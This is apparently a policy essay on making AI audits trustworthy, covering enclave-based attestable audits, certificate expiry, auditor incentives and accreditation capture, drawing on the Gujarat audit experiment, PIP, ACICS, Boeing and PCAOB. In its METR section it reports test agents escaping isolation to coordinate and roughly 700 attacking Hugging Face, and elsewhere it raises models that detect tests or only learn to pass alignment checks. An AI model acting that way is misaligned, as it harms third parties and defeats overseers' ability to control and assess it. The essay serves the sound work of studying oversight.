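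Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working prototype. It uses secure enclaves, sealed areas of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. The procedure works as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and its questions.
2. An enclave starts up from published software and creates a new encryption key. The chip signs a statement of which software is running, and the developer and auditor check the signature.
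3. The developer sends its encrypted weights and the auditor sends its encrypted tests. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The enclave computes a hash of the model and of the tests, runs the tests, and produces a single score.
5. The chip signs a record that links the hashes to the score, and the enclave publishes the record in a public log.
6. To serve customers, the developer loads the model into another enclave. This enclave computes the model's hash again and stops if it doesn't match the log.
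7. A customer sends an encrypted question. The answer comes back with a signed record that links it to the question, the model and the test score, and the customer's software checks the record against the log.

Step 6 would stop a reseller that tried to substitute a cheaper model, and the telephone company wouldn't need statistics to detect the substitution. If a model leaked an address, the company could use the signed record to prove which model it was.

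The prototype was far too slow for a call center. It ran a compressed version of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on ordinary processors and produced fewer than two tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor without an enclave. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expected that graphics processors with built-in security would reduce the overhead to about a factor of five. But in 2025, these processors couldn't work together securely on a model too large for one of them.

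Buyers would also have to trust the maker of the hardware, which in the prototype was Amazon. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Running the audit on several manufacturers' hardware would make the result more trustworthy but give thieves more places to steal the weights or the test questions.

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust a chip maker. They let a developer prove mathematically that a particular model produced an answer without revealing anything about its weights. But Schnabl and colleagues described existing proofs as orders of magnitude slower than their own method, and Ristea and Mavroudis still treated them as a research topic in May 2026. Even a hundredfold slowdown would turn a three-second answer into a five-minute one. Spot checks might become practical before proofs for every call do.

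The signed record proves that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, but neither technology can show that the model is safe. Gray Swan's stronger attacker made the earlier results for Claude Opus 5 obsolete, yet the model's hash would still have matched the record. A model that can detect a test could do so inside an enclave too. The log may also omit the subscriber database and tools that the telephone company connected afterward.

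Relying on the hash alone could even discourage safety improvements. If a developer retrains a model to resist a newly discovered attack, the logged hash still matches only the old, vulnerable version. Cryptography can greatly reduce the need to trust an auditor to report the score honestly, but buyers still need someone competent to choose the tests and decide when they are out of date.

### Making certificates expire

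Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, a notified body's certificate lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for stand-alone high-risk systems. The notified body can renew it after a reassessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a set deadline.

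A high-risk system also needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification," which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes don't count if the provider defined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. This is a sensible way to allow routine updates, as long as the assessor examines the limits on them as carefully as the system itself.

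Four years is a long time for a language model. Three of Facchini's four models were gone from their original service within a year. The rule about changes therefore matters more than the time limit, but it is vague. Abraham and Bucknall complain that AI rules seldom specify how much a system's behavior has to change before it needs retesting. The European Commission's guidance for general-purpose models gives an indicative threshold based on computing power. That may work for fine-tuning, but rewriting the system prompt takes almost no computing power and could make the model leak far more. An ordinary customer-service model would usually fall outside the high-risk rules anyway.

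Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead. A large change in capabilities or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable shift in answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. A change to a component such as a filter, tool or routing rule would require the developer to disclose it within a set time. Disclosure alone seems too weak for a leak claim, because switching off one filter could do more damage than replacing the weights. A certifier could instead list the components whose replacement suspends the certificate until someone retests the service.

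Brundage and colleagues want a similar system, which they call live certification. Each certificate would name the model version, safety configuration and deployment route it depends on, and say which changes require a new review. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as safety culture, once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor the configuration automatically. Aviation regulators already require organizations to apply to amend their approval when changes mean they no longer meet its terms. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change to an AI system must be to require a new review. A certificate also needs an end date even if the system stays the same, because attackers keep getting better.

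Retests can also produce false alarms. Suppose the certifier repeats its March test after every monthly update, making 10,000 attempts and allowing up to four leaks. A model whose true leak rate is still 4 in 10,000 would fail 37% of these retests by chance, and would almost certainly fail at least once in a year. With 30,000 attempts, the certifier could allow twenty leaks and still reject about 96% of models that leak at the full rate of 1 in 1,000. The unchanged model would then fail only about 1% of retests, and would have a 13% chance of failing at least one of twelve.

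Automated attackers can make 30,000 attempts after every update, but 500 human testers can't come back every month. A workable certificate might therefore require an automated test before each release and a new round of human attacks every year. AIUC-1's quarterly retests are a start, but a harmful update could be released between them.

Urgent repairs need an exception. If criminals find a wording that reliably extracts addresses, the developer should fix the model that day without waiting for a retest. The certificate would lapse until the new test results came in, and the telephone company would add its own identity check in the meantime.

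## Do auditors tell the truth when the audited company pays?

Monthly retests and expiry dates protect the telephone company only if the auditor reports bad results. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $500,000 a year, and the auditor discovers that an update has made the customer-service model leak five times as often as the developer claims. SB 813 forbids a fee that depends on the result, but the auditor knows that the developer can hire someone else next year.

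It is hard to find out how often auditors give in to the companies that pay them, because their own report is usually the only record of what they saw. To check a report, someone has to measure the same thing again and compare the results. Researchers did this with industrial pollution in India, and their experiment is probably the best evidence on the question.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier industrial plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays a private firm to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator can fine or close a plant that breaks the rules.

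This system had many of the protections that people now propose for AI auditors. The regulator certified the auditors and renewed their certification every two years. Each four-person team needed degrees in specified subjects and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

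Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all said the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (a little under $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors probably reported measurements they had not taken.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants that were subject to these private audits in two industrial regions. The researchers left 240 plants in the old system and randomly selected the other 233 for a reformed one, which worked as follows:

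1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

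Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants in the old system, whose auditors did not know this might happen. In 29% of cases, these auditors had falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of their readings fell just below the limit, presumably because a narrow pass looked convincing enough and gave the regulator no reason to act.

In the reformed system, false reports of compliance were 23 percentage points less common, a drop of about 80%. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at the others. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them.

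The 29% is a share of all readings, including those that complied, so the false-pass rate, the share of failing readings that auditors passed, must have been higher. If half of all readings should have failed, for example, the false-pass rate was 58%.

The same audit firms were more honest when the plant didn't choose them and someone might check their readings, so better auditors would not have solved the problem. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked in both systems at once, and the results held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's work in one system with its own work in the other.

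### A package that nobody has taken apart

Duflo and colleagues introduced most of these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts support one another. An auditor with a higher fee could still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings. An auditor who faced checks but depended on plants for work would still gain from a reputation for leniency. And an auditor assigned by the regulator but paid the old price couldn't afford to do the measurements.

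The researchers' cost estimates suggest that higher pay was not enough by itself. The reform raised the average payment by 21,000 rupees, but taking the measurements properly cost an estimated 26,000 rupees more than skipping them. An average auditor who stopped inventing readings therefore lost about 5,000 rupees per audit. Auditors probably accepted that loss because they feared the colleges' visits and losing future work. Duflo and colleagues also found non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy further improved reporting in the second year.

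The experiment supports having a public body assign AI auditors, since assigned auditors told the truth far more often. But a clearinghouse that assigned auditors without re-testing their work would adopt only part of the reform. The old system already had rotation and certification, and they were not enough to keep auditors truthful.

More inspections did not have the same effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report for the funder 3ie, describes a separate trial in which retired staff of the regulator raised the number of government inspections from roughly two to four per plant each year. The regulator cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly in the preliminary results. The report attributes this to the several steps that still lay between an inspection and the threat of punishment. An honest AI audit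 may be just as ineffective if the telephone company and the regulator do not act on it.

The 29% figure from Gujarat may not apply to AI audits. Plants there were paying less than an honest audit cost, while the cheapest frontier AI audit that Brundage and colleagues describe costs about $300,000, and the few organizations that do such work have reputations to protect. But AI developers choose their auditors, and outsiders rarely repeat the tests. That is enough to reward lenient auditors, even if AI auditors start out more honest.

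The experiment also left open whether plants would pay into a central fund, because the researchers raised the money themselves. But in both years, more audit firms volunteered for the reformed system than it needed.

### Credit ratings and factory audits

The same problem appears in richer countries and in work that is harder to fake. Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower often pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

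Griffin and Tang (2011) compared how two teams at a single rating agency judged collateralized debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors in slices. The surveillance team, which monitored existing ratings, was more accurate than the more business-minded team that issued them. The difference between the two teams' judgments also predicted later downgrades. The teams differed in accuracy even though they had the same employer, so an AI auditor might gain something by keeping its testers away from the staff who sell to developers.

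Short, Toffel and Hugill's *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply large brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when someone on the audit team had audited the factory before, or when the team had less training or experience. The audits were not randomly assigned, and buyers may have paid for them mainly where they expected trouble, so the study is weaker evidence about payment than the Gujarat experiment. It still suggests that changing who pays would leave some problems in place, such as auditors growing comfortable with people they know.

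Buyers could pay for AI audits too, as investors do for some ratings. If 1,000 customers split the cost, each would pay little, but if payment is voluntary, each can hope that the other 999 will pay. Very large customers might pay anyway. Smaller ones would need a subscription service that kept its reports from non-subscribers, so the public would know less.

### The implants that TÜV Rheinland never tested

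A certificate can be badly wrong even if the auditor doesn't lie. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide, and filled many of them with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. PIP had chosen and paid the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to act as its notified body under EU law.

TÜV certified PIP's quality system, which let the company put the CE mark on its implants, declaring that they met EU rules. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV's auditors visited the company eight times and announced every visit in advance. They did not test the implants or examine the business records, which might have shown how little medical gel PIP was buying. French inspectors discovered the industrial silicone in March 2010. PIP's founder told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from TÜV, and a French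 court later convicted him of fraud.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV for €40,000. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device might not meet the requirements had to take all the steps necessary to fulfill its obligations. The court left it to national law whether patients could claim damages.

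Schmitt lost in Germany later that year. But in 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted in another case that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients. In 2021, more than a decade after the fraud came to light, the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV had been negligent.

The telephone company could face the same problem with a certificate for a developer's AI management system. An auditor might visit on an agreed date, read the procedure for approving updates and correctly conclude that it meets the standard, while the developer releases updates without following the procedure. This could happen even with an honest auditor, because the job didn't include testing the model that subscribers use.

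The EU has since changed the rules for medical devices. Under a regulation adopted in 2017, notified bodies must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test a sample of devices. These checks are similar to the repeat measurements in Gujarat, except that the original certifier does them and the manufacturer still pays.

### Evaluators who take no fee

Some AI evaluators avoid the payment problem by not charging the companies they evaluate. METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report, is funded by donations. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies have given it free tokens and access to their models. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

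An investigation that a company invites can produce findings that embarrass it, as METR's work on a security incident at OpenAI shows. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to examine the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and how about 700 of them joined the attack. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI had no obligation to make this much public.

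METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits to run its analysis. The credits were probably a minor influence, because they were worth less than 1% of the money METR had just raised and the investigation used them up. METR depended much more on OpenAI for access. OpenAI decided which questions the investigators would answer and excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of its infrastructure, and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR could therefore describe the attack honestly without telling readers whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

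METR's first visit to OpenAI lasted two days. After METR pointed out gaps in the data and asked for more access, OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided a fuller set of transcripts. OpenAI could still redact any non-public information. METR's private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

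In a footnote, METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with companies. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they wrote that this affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their substantive conclusions. Few auditors are this candid. The admission shows that an evaluator can feel pressure to stay on good terms with a company even when it doesn't need the company's money.

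Earlier in the year, METR had assessed risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR's need for good relations with the companies also shaped that process, including its "silent exit option." If companies can leave without readers finding out, the published results will tend to come from those with less to hide.

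### Publishing the verdict without the evidence

METR has criticized the companies it depends on. In a May review, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about models automating AI research. METR published both the original review and an updated one, and explained the differences.

Anthropic's terms for outside reviews have varied. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic had been able to edit before METR approved the final text. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked their review entirely. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

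| METR's work | What METR could examine | The company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident, August | More than 1,000 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files, over six days at OpenAI | Could redact non-public information |
| Mythos 5.1, September | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview, and the model for ten business days | Could edit the summary before METR signed off |
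| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact the review |
| Research acceleration, November | About 11 weeks of internal data, plus staff interviews | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

The November work produced a disagreement that outsiders would otherwise have missed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The company put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two in the public version, but in the private version it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

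This matters because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for such acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. An outsider with only the public report could not have made this criticism with much confidence.

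Readers still had to take a lot on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and say where a redaction mattered. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might help other labs go faster.

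The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggested that Congress should subpoena Anthropic to see the rest. Lawmakers could give an auditor's regulator a standing right to demand redacted material. The telephone company still wouldn't see the secrets, but someone other than the developer could check whether the auditor's conclusion followed from them.

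Access has continued to grow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that by October 2026 six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic could still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

### What each remedy would change

Donations can fund a few investigations but would be hard to extend to a whole industry. METR's $71 million would pay for 71 audits at $1 million each if METR spent it on nothing else. Donors can also bias an evaluator, for instance if they give because they already believe AI is dangerous.

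A compulsory fee from all large developers could raise more money and continue from year to year, but auditors would also have to be assigned, because developers could otherwise still favor lenient firms. Assignment works better when auditors can't lose access for being critical. A clearinghouse would need the power to make a developer admit the assigned team, hand over test logs and let the team publish unfavorable conclusions.

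Liability gives auditors a reason to be careful, provided someone is likely to discover their mistakes. For example, an auditor might keep a $500,000 contract by passing a model that leaks too often, but owe $5 million if anyone found out. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the expected penalty is $250,000, so the auditor can expect to profit from lying. Raising the chance to 50% makes the expected penalty $2.5 million, which is more than the contract is worth.

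Liability can also make honest auditors too cautious. If they risk ruin whenever an attacker finds a new trick, they may refuse to audit models or write certificates so narrow that buyers can't use them. A better rule would hold them responsible for negligence and false reporting, such as skipping agreed tests or omitting leaks, but not for missing attacks that no competent tester would have tried. The PIP cases suggest that lawmakers should write these duties down in advance.

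Re-testing would probably add more to current AI audits than any other part of the Gujarat reform, because it makes false reports more likely to be discovered under any payment system. It would also let a clearinghouse reward accurate auditors with better pay or more assignments. Someone other than the original auditor should do the re-testing, and neither the auditor nor the developer should know in advance which results will be checked.

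### Measuring the model again

Repeating a measurement in Gujarat meant traveling to the plant, collecting samples and sending them to a laboratory, so it cost about as much as the first measurement. The plant's emissions might also have changed in the meantime. With a language model, most of the expense is in recruiting attackers and designing attacks. A re-tester can run the saved attacks on an identical copy of the model for little more than the price of the computing.

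Suppose the auditor reports four leaks in 10,000 attempts, and an independent laboratory repeats a random 2,000 of them. If the reported rate is right and the attempts are independent, the laboratory should find about one leak, with less than a 1% chance of finding four or more. If the real rate is ten times the reported one, it should find about eight, with a 96% chance of finding at least four. At ten cents a conversation, the check would cost $200. The laboratory should also read the auditor's saved transcripts, in case the auditor ran the tests properly but left some leaks out of its report.

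A polluting plant can pass a second test only by emitting less, at least while the inspectors are there, but a dishonest developer can train its filters to block the 10,000 saved attacks and leave the model just as vulnerable to new ones. The laboratory therefore needs a sealed copy of the version that the auditor tested, and some new attacks for the version that subscribers use. New attacks cost more, especially when skilled people have to invent them.

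Re-testing also can't reveal that the auditor chose easy attacks. If the auditor never had anyone pose as a technician, repeating the test will produce the same low leak rate. To detect this, an independent laboratory would have to design its own test for at least some audits, but the two results might then differ even if the auditor was honest. A model that recognizes tests may also behave equally well for both laboratories, just as a plant might run its filters only on days when it expected auditors.

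Auditors' findings are much harder to check when there is no agreed way to measure what they report. The engineering colleges in Gujarat used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, so large, repeated differences between their results were evidence of false reporting. But Brinsa reports that METR's benchmark-based estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the assumed difficulty of the tasks. Two honest teams could disagree by that much, so paying them according to accuracy would be unfair.

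Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR employees who investigated the Hugging Face incident, has the same concern about the risk of losing control of AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught their models to do well on them. Until researchers agree on better measurements, outsiders can judge an auditor's conclusion about this only by examining the evidence behind it, which developers often have commercial reasons to keep secret.

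## Does accreditation keep auditors honest?

An accreditor can examine evidence the public never sees. If the auditor of the customer-service model counted forty leaks and reported four, its accreditor could ask for the transcripts and find the other thirty-six. People who favor accredited private auditors count on this check to offset the influence of the developer's payments. But Gujarat's regulator also certified the state's pollution auditors, and they still often reported false readings.

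### What an accreditor does

Suppose a laboratory wants accreditation to test how often models leak private records. Under ISO/IEC 17011, the process goes roughly as follows:

1. The laboratory applies for a stated scope, and the accreditor reviews its procedures, staff qualifications and rules on conflicts of interest.
2. Assessors visit the laboratory, interview staff and read files from past jobs.
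3. Assessors watch the staff carry out a real test, which accreditors call witnessing.
4. People who took no part in the assessment decide whether to grant accreditation, and for what scope.
5. The accreditor checks a sample of the work at least every two years and reassesses the laboratory at least every five.
6. If the laboratory falls short, the accreditor can demand corrections, narrow the scope, or suspend or withdraw the accreditation.

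Accreditation is better at catching incompetence than dishonesty. A tester who doesn't know how to impersonate a technician will struggle in front of an assessor, but a dishonest tester can do the work properly on the day the assessor is watching. The reform in Gujarat relied on unannounced repeat measurements, which ordinary accreditation rarely includes.

### How accreditors lose their independence

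Accreditation capture occurs when an accreditor serves the auditors it oversees, or their clients, instead of the people who rely on the certificates. It can happen without bribery, because an accreditor loses fees when it withdraws an accreditation. If all auditors pay the same fee, withdrawing one accreditation costs the accreditor 5% of its fee income when it oversees twenty auditors and 25% when it oversees four.

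Competition makes this worse, because the United States has several accreditors and an auditor that dislikes a strict one can apply to another. Peer review, in which members of a profession check one another, has a similar weakness, because a firm that criticizes a colleague may later be reviewed by that colleague. Staff also move between accreditors, auditors and audited companies, and may not want to offend a future employer.

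An accreditor may also hesitate to withdraw an auditor's accreditation because doing so would harm the businesses that rely on its certificates. If the auditor has certified thirty models, withdrawal casts doubt on all thirty certificates, and thousands of businesses may have to find other evidence that the models are safe. The accreditor may therefore be tempted to give the auditor another chance, especially if the auditor is large.

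### A college accreditor run by college executives

The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) had most of these problems. American students can use federal grants and loans only at colleges approved by an accreditor that the Department of Education recognizes. ACICS assessed colleges directly, so it resembled an AI auditor, and the department resembled the auditor's accreditor.

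ProPublica's *Who's Regulating For-Profit Schools* reports that the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) was funded by fees from its member colleges. Two-thirds of its commissioners since 2010 worked as executives at for-profit colleges while they served. One was an executive vice president of Corinthian Colleges, a chain that received about $1.4 billion a year in federal aid. ACICS accredited 35 Corinthian campuses in 2005 and 57 in 2013. In 2014 it put one of them on its honor roll. Months later, the Education Department stepped in and the chain closed or sold its campuses. ACICS had not revoked accreditation from any of them.

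ACICS answered that commissioners never took part in decisions about their own colleges. This rule prevents the most obvious abuse, but executives still judge competitors who may later judge them. The council was also slow to look for evidence of its own. According to ProPublica's *Head of Accreditor for For-Profit Colleges Leaves Amid Growing Scrutiny*, ACICS's chief executive argued that the many government investigations of Corinthian gave the council no evidence to act on until they produced outcomes.

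The Education Department withdrew its recognition of ACICS in December 2016, when ACICS oversaw 237 institutions with about 361,000 students. In March 2018 a federal judge found that the department had failed to consider relevant material. Cooley's *ACICS Recognition Reinstated* (2018) puts that material at more than 36,000 pages. Education Secretary Betsy DeVos restored recognition temporarily in April and permanently later that year. Higher Ed Dive reported that about 70 institutions still had ACICS accreditation by then.

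ACICS had also accredited Reagan National University in South Dakota. In a 2020 investigation, *USA Today* couldn't verify that the university had any students, faculty or classrooms, according to Higher Ed Dive. The US Department of Education made its final decision to end recognition of ACICS on August 19, 2022 (*Termination of the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools*). ACICS (2022) maintained that it had substantially complied with the rules, but chose to dissolve instead of appealing.

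The department therefore took almost six years to remove an accreditor it had first judged unfit in 2016, and colleges then had another 18 months to find a replacement. On that schedule, the customer-service model's twelve-month claim would expire long before anyone acted against its auditor. The department's own mistake caused part of the delay, so an AI accreditor needs to keep complete records and consider the auditor's defense if its decisions are to survive in court.

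### Boeing's employees as the government's eyes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets a unit of Boeing employees certify parts of the company's aircraft. Boeing pays these employees, but they are supposed to act for the FAA. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that by 2016 the agency had delegated 87% of the certification work on the 737 MAX.

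The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the crashes and blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, as well as "regulatory capture" of the FAA.

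In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test result, but the committee's staff found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

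The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process for certifying the 737 MAX. But the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, until after the first crash. An AI accreditor could make the same mistake if it checked that an auditor had completed every required step but lacked the expertise to notice that the auditor's tests had missed an important attack.

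This case is closer to a developer's internal safety team than to a third-party certifier, since private AI auditors would at least not be the developer's employees. It is most relevant to whether the accreditor has enough expertise, because if only the people it oversees understand the technology, it has to take their word for a great deal.

The FAA took back from Boeing the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. In January 2024, a door plug blew out of a 737-9 MAX that Boeing had delivered about two months earlier (Department of Transportation OIG, 2024). From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) found comparable production quality in both sets of weeks over eight months and returned the authority to Boeing on July 20, 2026.

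AI accreditors could copy this comparison by testing every second update themselves. The comparison is limited because Boeing could behave well during the trial to regain its authority. Final checks on each aircraft are also meant to catch production faults, so they might never reveal a design flaw like the one in MCAS.

### Europe's answer to weak supervisors

Since 2010, EU Regulation 765/2008 has restricted competition between accreditors. Each member state that accredits certifiers has a single national accreditation body, which can't operate for profit or compete with certifiers or with other countries' accreditors. A certifier normally has to use the accreditor in its own country, so it can't threaten to switch to a more lenient one.

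The rule doesn't remove every source of capture, since national accreditors may still charge fees, employ people from the industry and hesitate to close a large certifier. The regulation also didn't require governments to use their national accreditors when assessing and designating the notified bodies that certify medical devices, so a weak government authority could leave a weak certifier in business.

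After the PIP breast-implant scandal, the EU adopted rules in 2013 that required outside review of medical-device certifiers, known as notified bodies. A member state could designate one only after a joint assessment with experts from the European Commission and other member states, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The rules, published on EUR-Lex, cite the risk that certifiers will lack competence in new technologies as products change faster. They also note that the time between supervisory visits varied among national authorities.

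Voluntary joint audits had started earlier in 2013. By October, according to Clinica's *Notified bodies dropping like flies* (2013), at least two notified bodies had lost their designation, two were under suspension and two had withdrawn voluntarily. Others had kept their designation for a narrower range of products. National authorities had allowed all of them to operate, so the joint teams probably caught weaknesses the authorities had missed or tolerated.

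The number of notified bodies was still falling in 2015. Team-NB's *EU notified body numbers still yet to bottom out* (2015) attributes the withdrawals to new rules, the results of official audits, and mergers. Team-NB is an association of notified bodies. Because some bodies left through mergers, the decline doesn't measure how many were incompetent. It is also weak evidence of whether the devices became safer.

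Stricter supervision also reduced capacity. Notified bodies had to reapply under the 2017 medical device regulation. RAPS's *EC Designates Third Notified Body Under MDR* reports that 52 applications and 33 joint assessments had led to only four designations when the third was announced in 2019. The EU later gave manufacturers more time to obtain new certificates, partly because notified bodies couldn't keep up. AI regulators may face the same choice between delaying certification and lowering their standards for auditors.

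### What happened when inspectors read the audits

The best-known model for an AI accreditor is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Before then, auditors of public companies relied on peer review. The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees. Most of its money comes from public companies and brokers rather than from audit firms, and only two of its five board members may be or have been certified public accountants.

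PCAOB inspectors examine individual audits as well as a firm's procedures. They choose most of these audits because they look risky and some at random, then check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. A "Part I.A deficiency" means the auditor didn't have enough when it signed. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest deficiency rates.

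| Firm | Deficient audits, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

A deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts are wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) points out in its Deloitte report. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), the audit industry's own body, counted only one audit that led to a restatement of accounts among the 312 inspected at the six firms in 2025. But an AI auditor whose work was deficient in the same way would have certified the leak rate without enough evidence, even if the rate later turned out to be right.

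The improvement in 2025 may come from better auditors or from more lenient inspectors. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who spent twelve years as a PCAOB lawyer, is skeptical in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). He calculates that the four largest firms would have had a combined rate of 14% to 17% if the earlier trend had continued, and he puts the odds that chance alone explains EY's drop at about 1 in 6,000.

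Kramer is suspicious mostly because of changes at the regulator. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. The new chair and his chief of staff came from EY, as did the SEC's chief accountant. A year earlier the PCAOB had dated all four firms' reports the same day, but this time the dates were spread over about nine weeks, with EY's last. Audit firms can privately ask the board, and then the SEC, to change findings before publication. Kramer thinks some firms may have succeeded, but he acknowledges this is speculation.

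The PCAOB also had less money and punished fewer auditors. Its 2026 budget is $362.1 million (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%*, 2025). Its fines fell by half in 2025, to about $17.6 million (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*, 2026).

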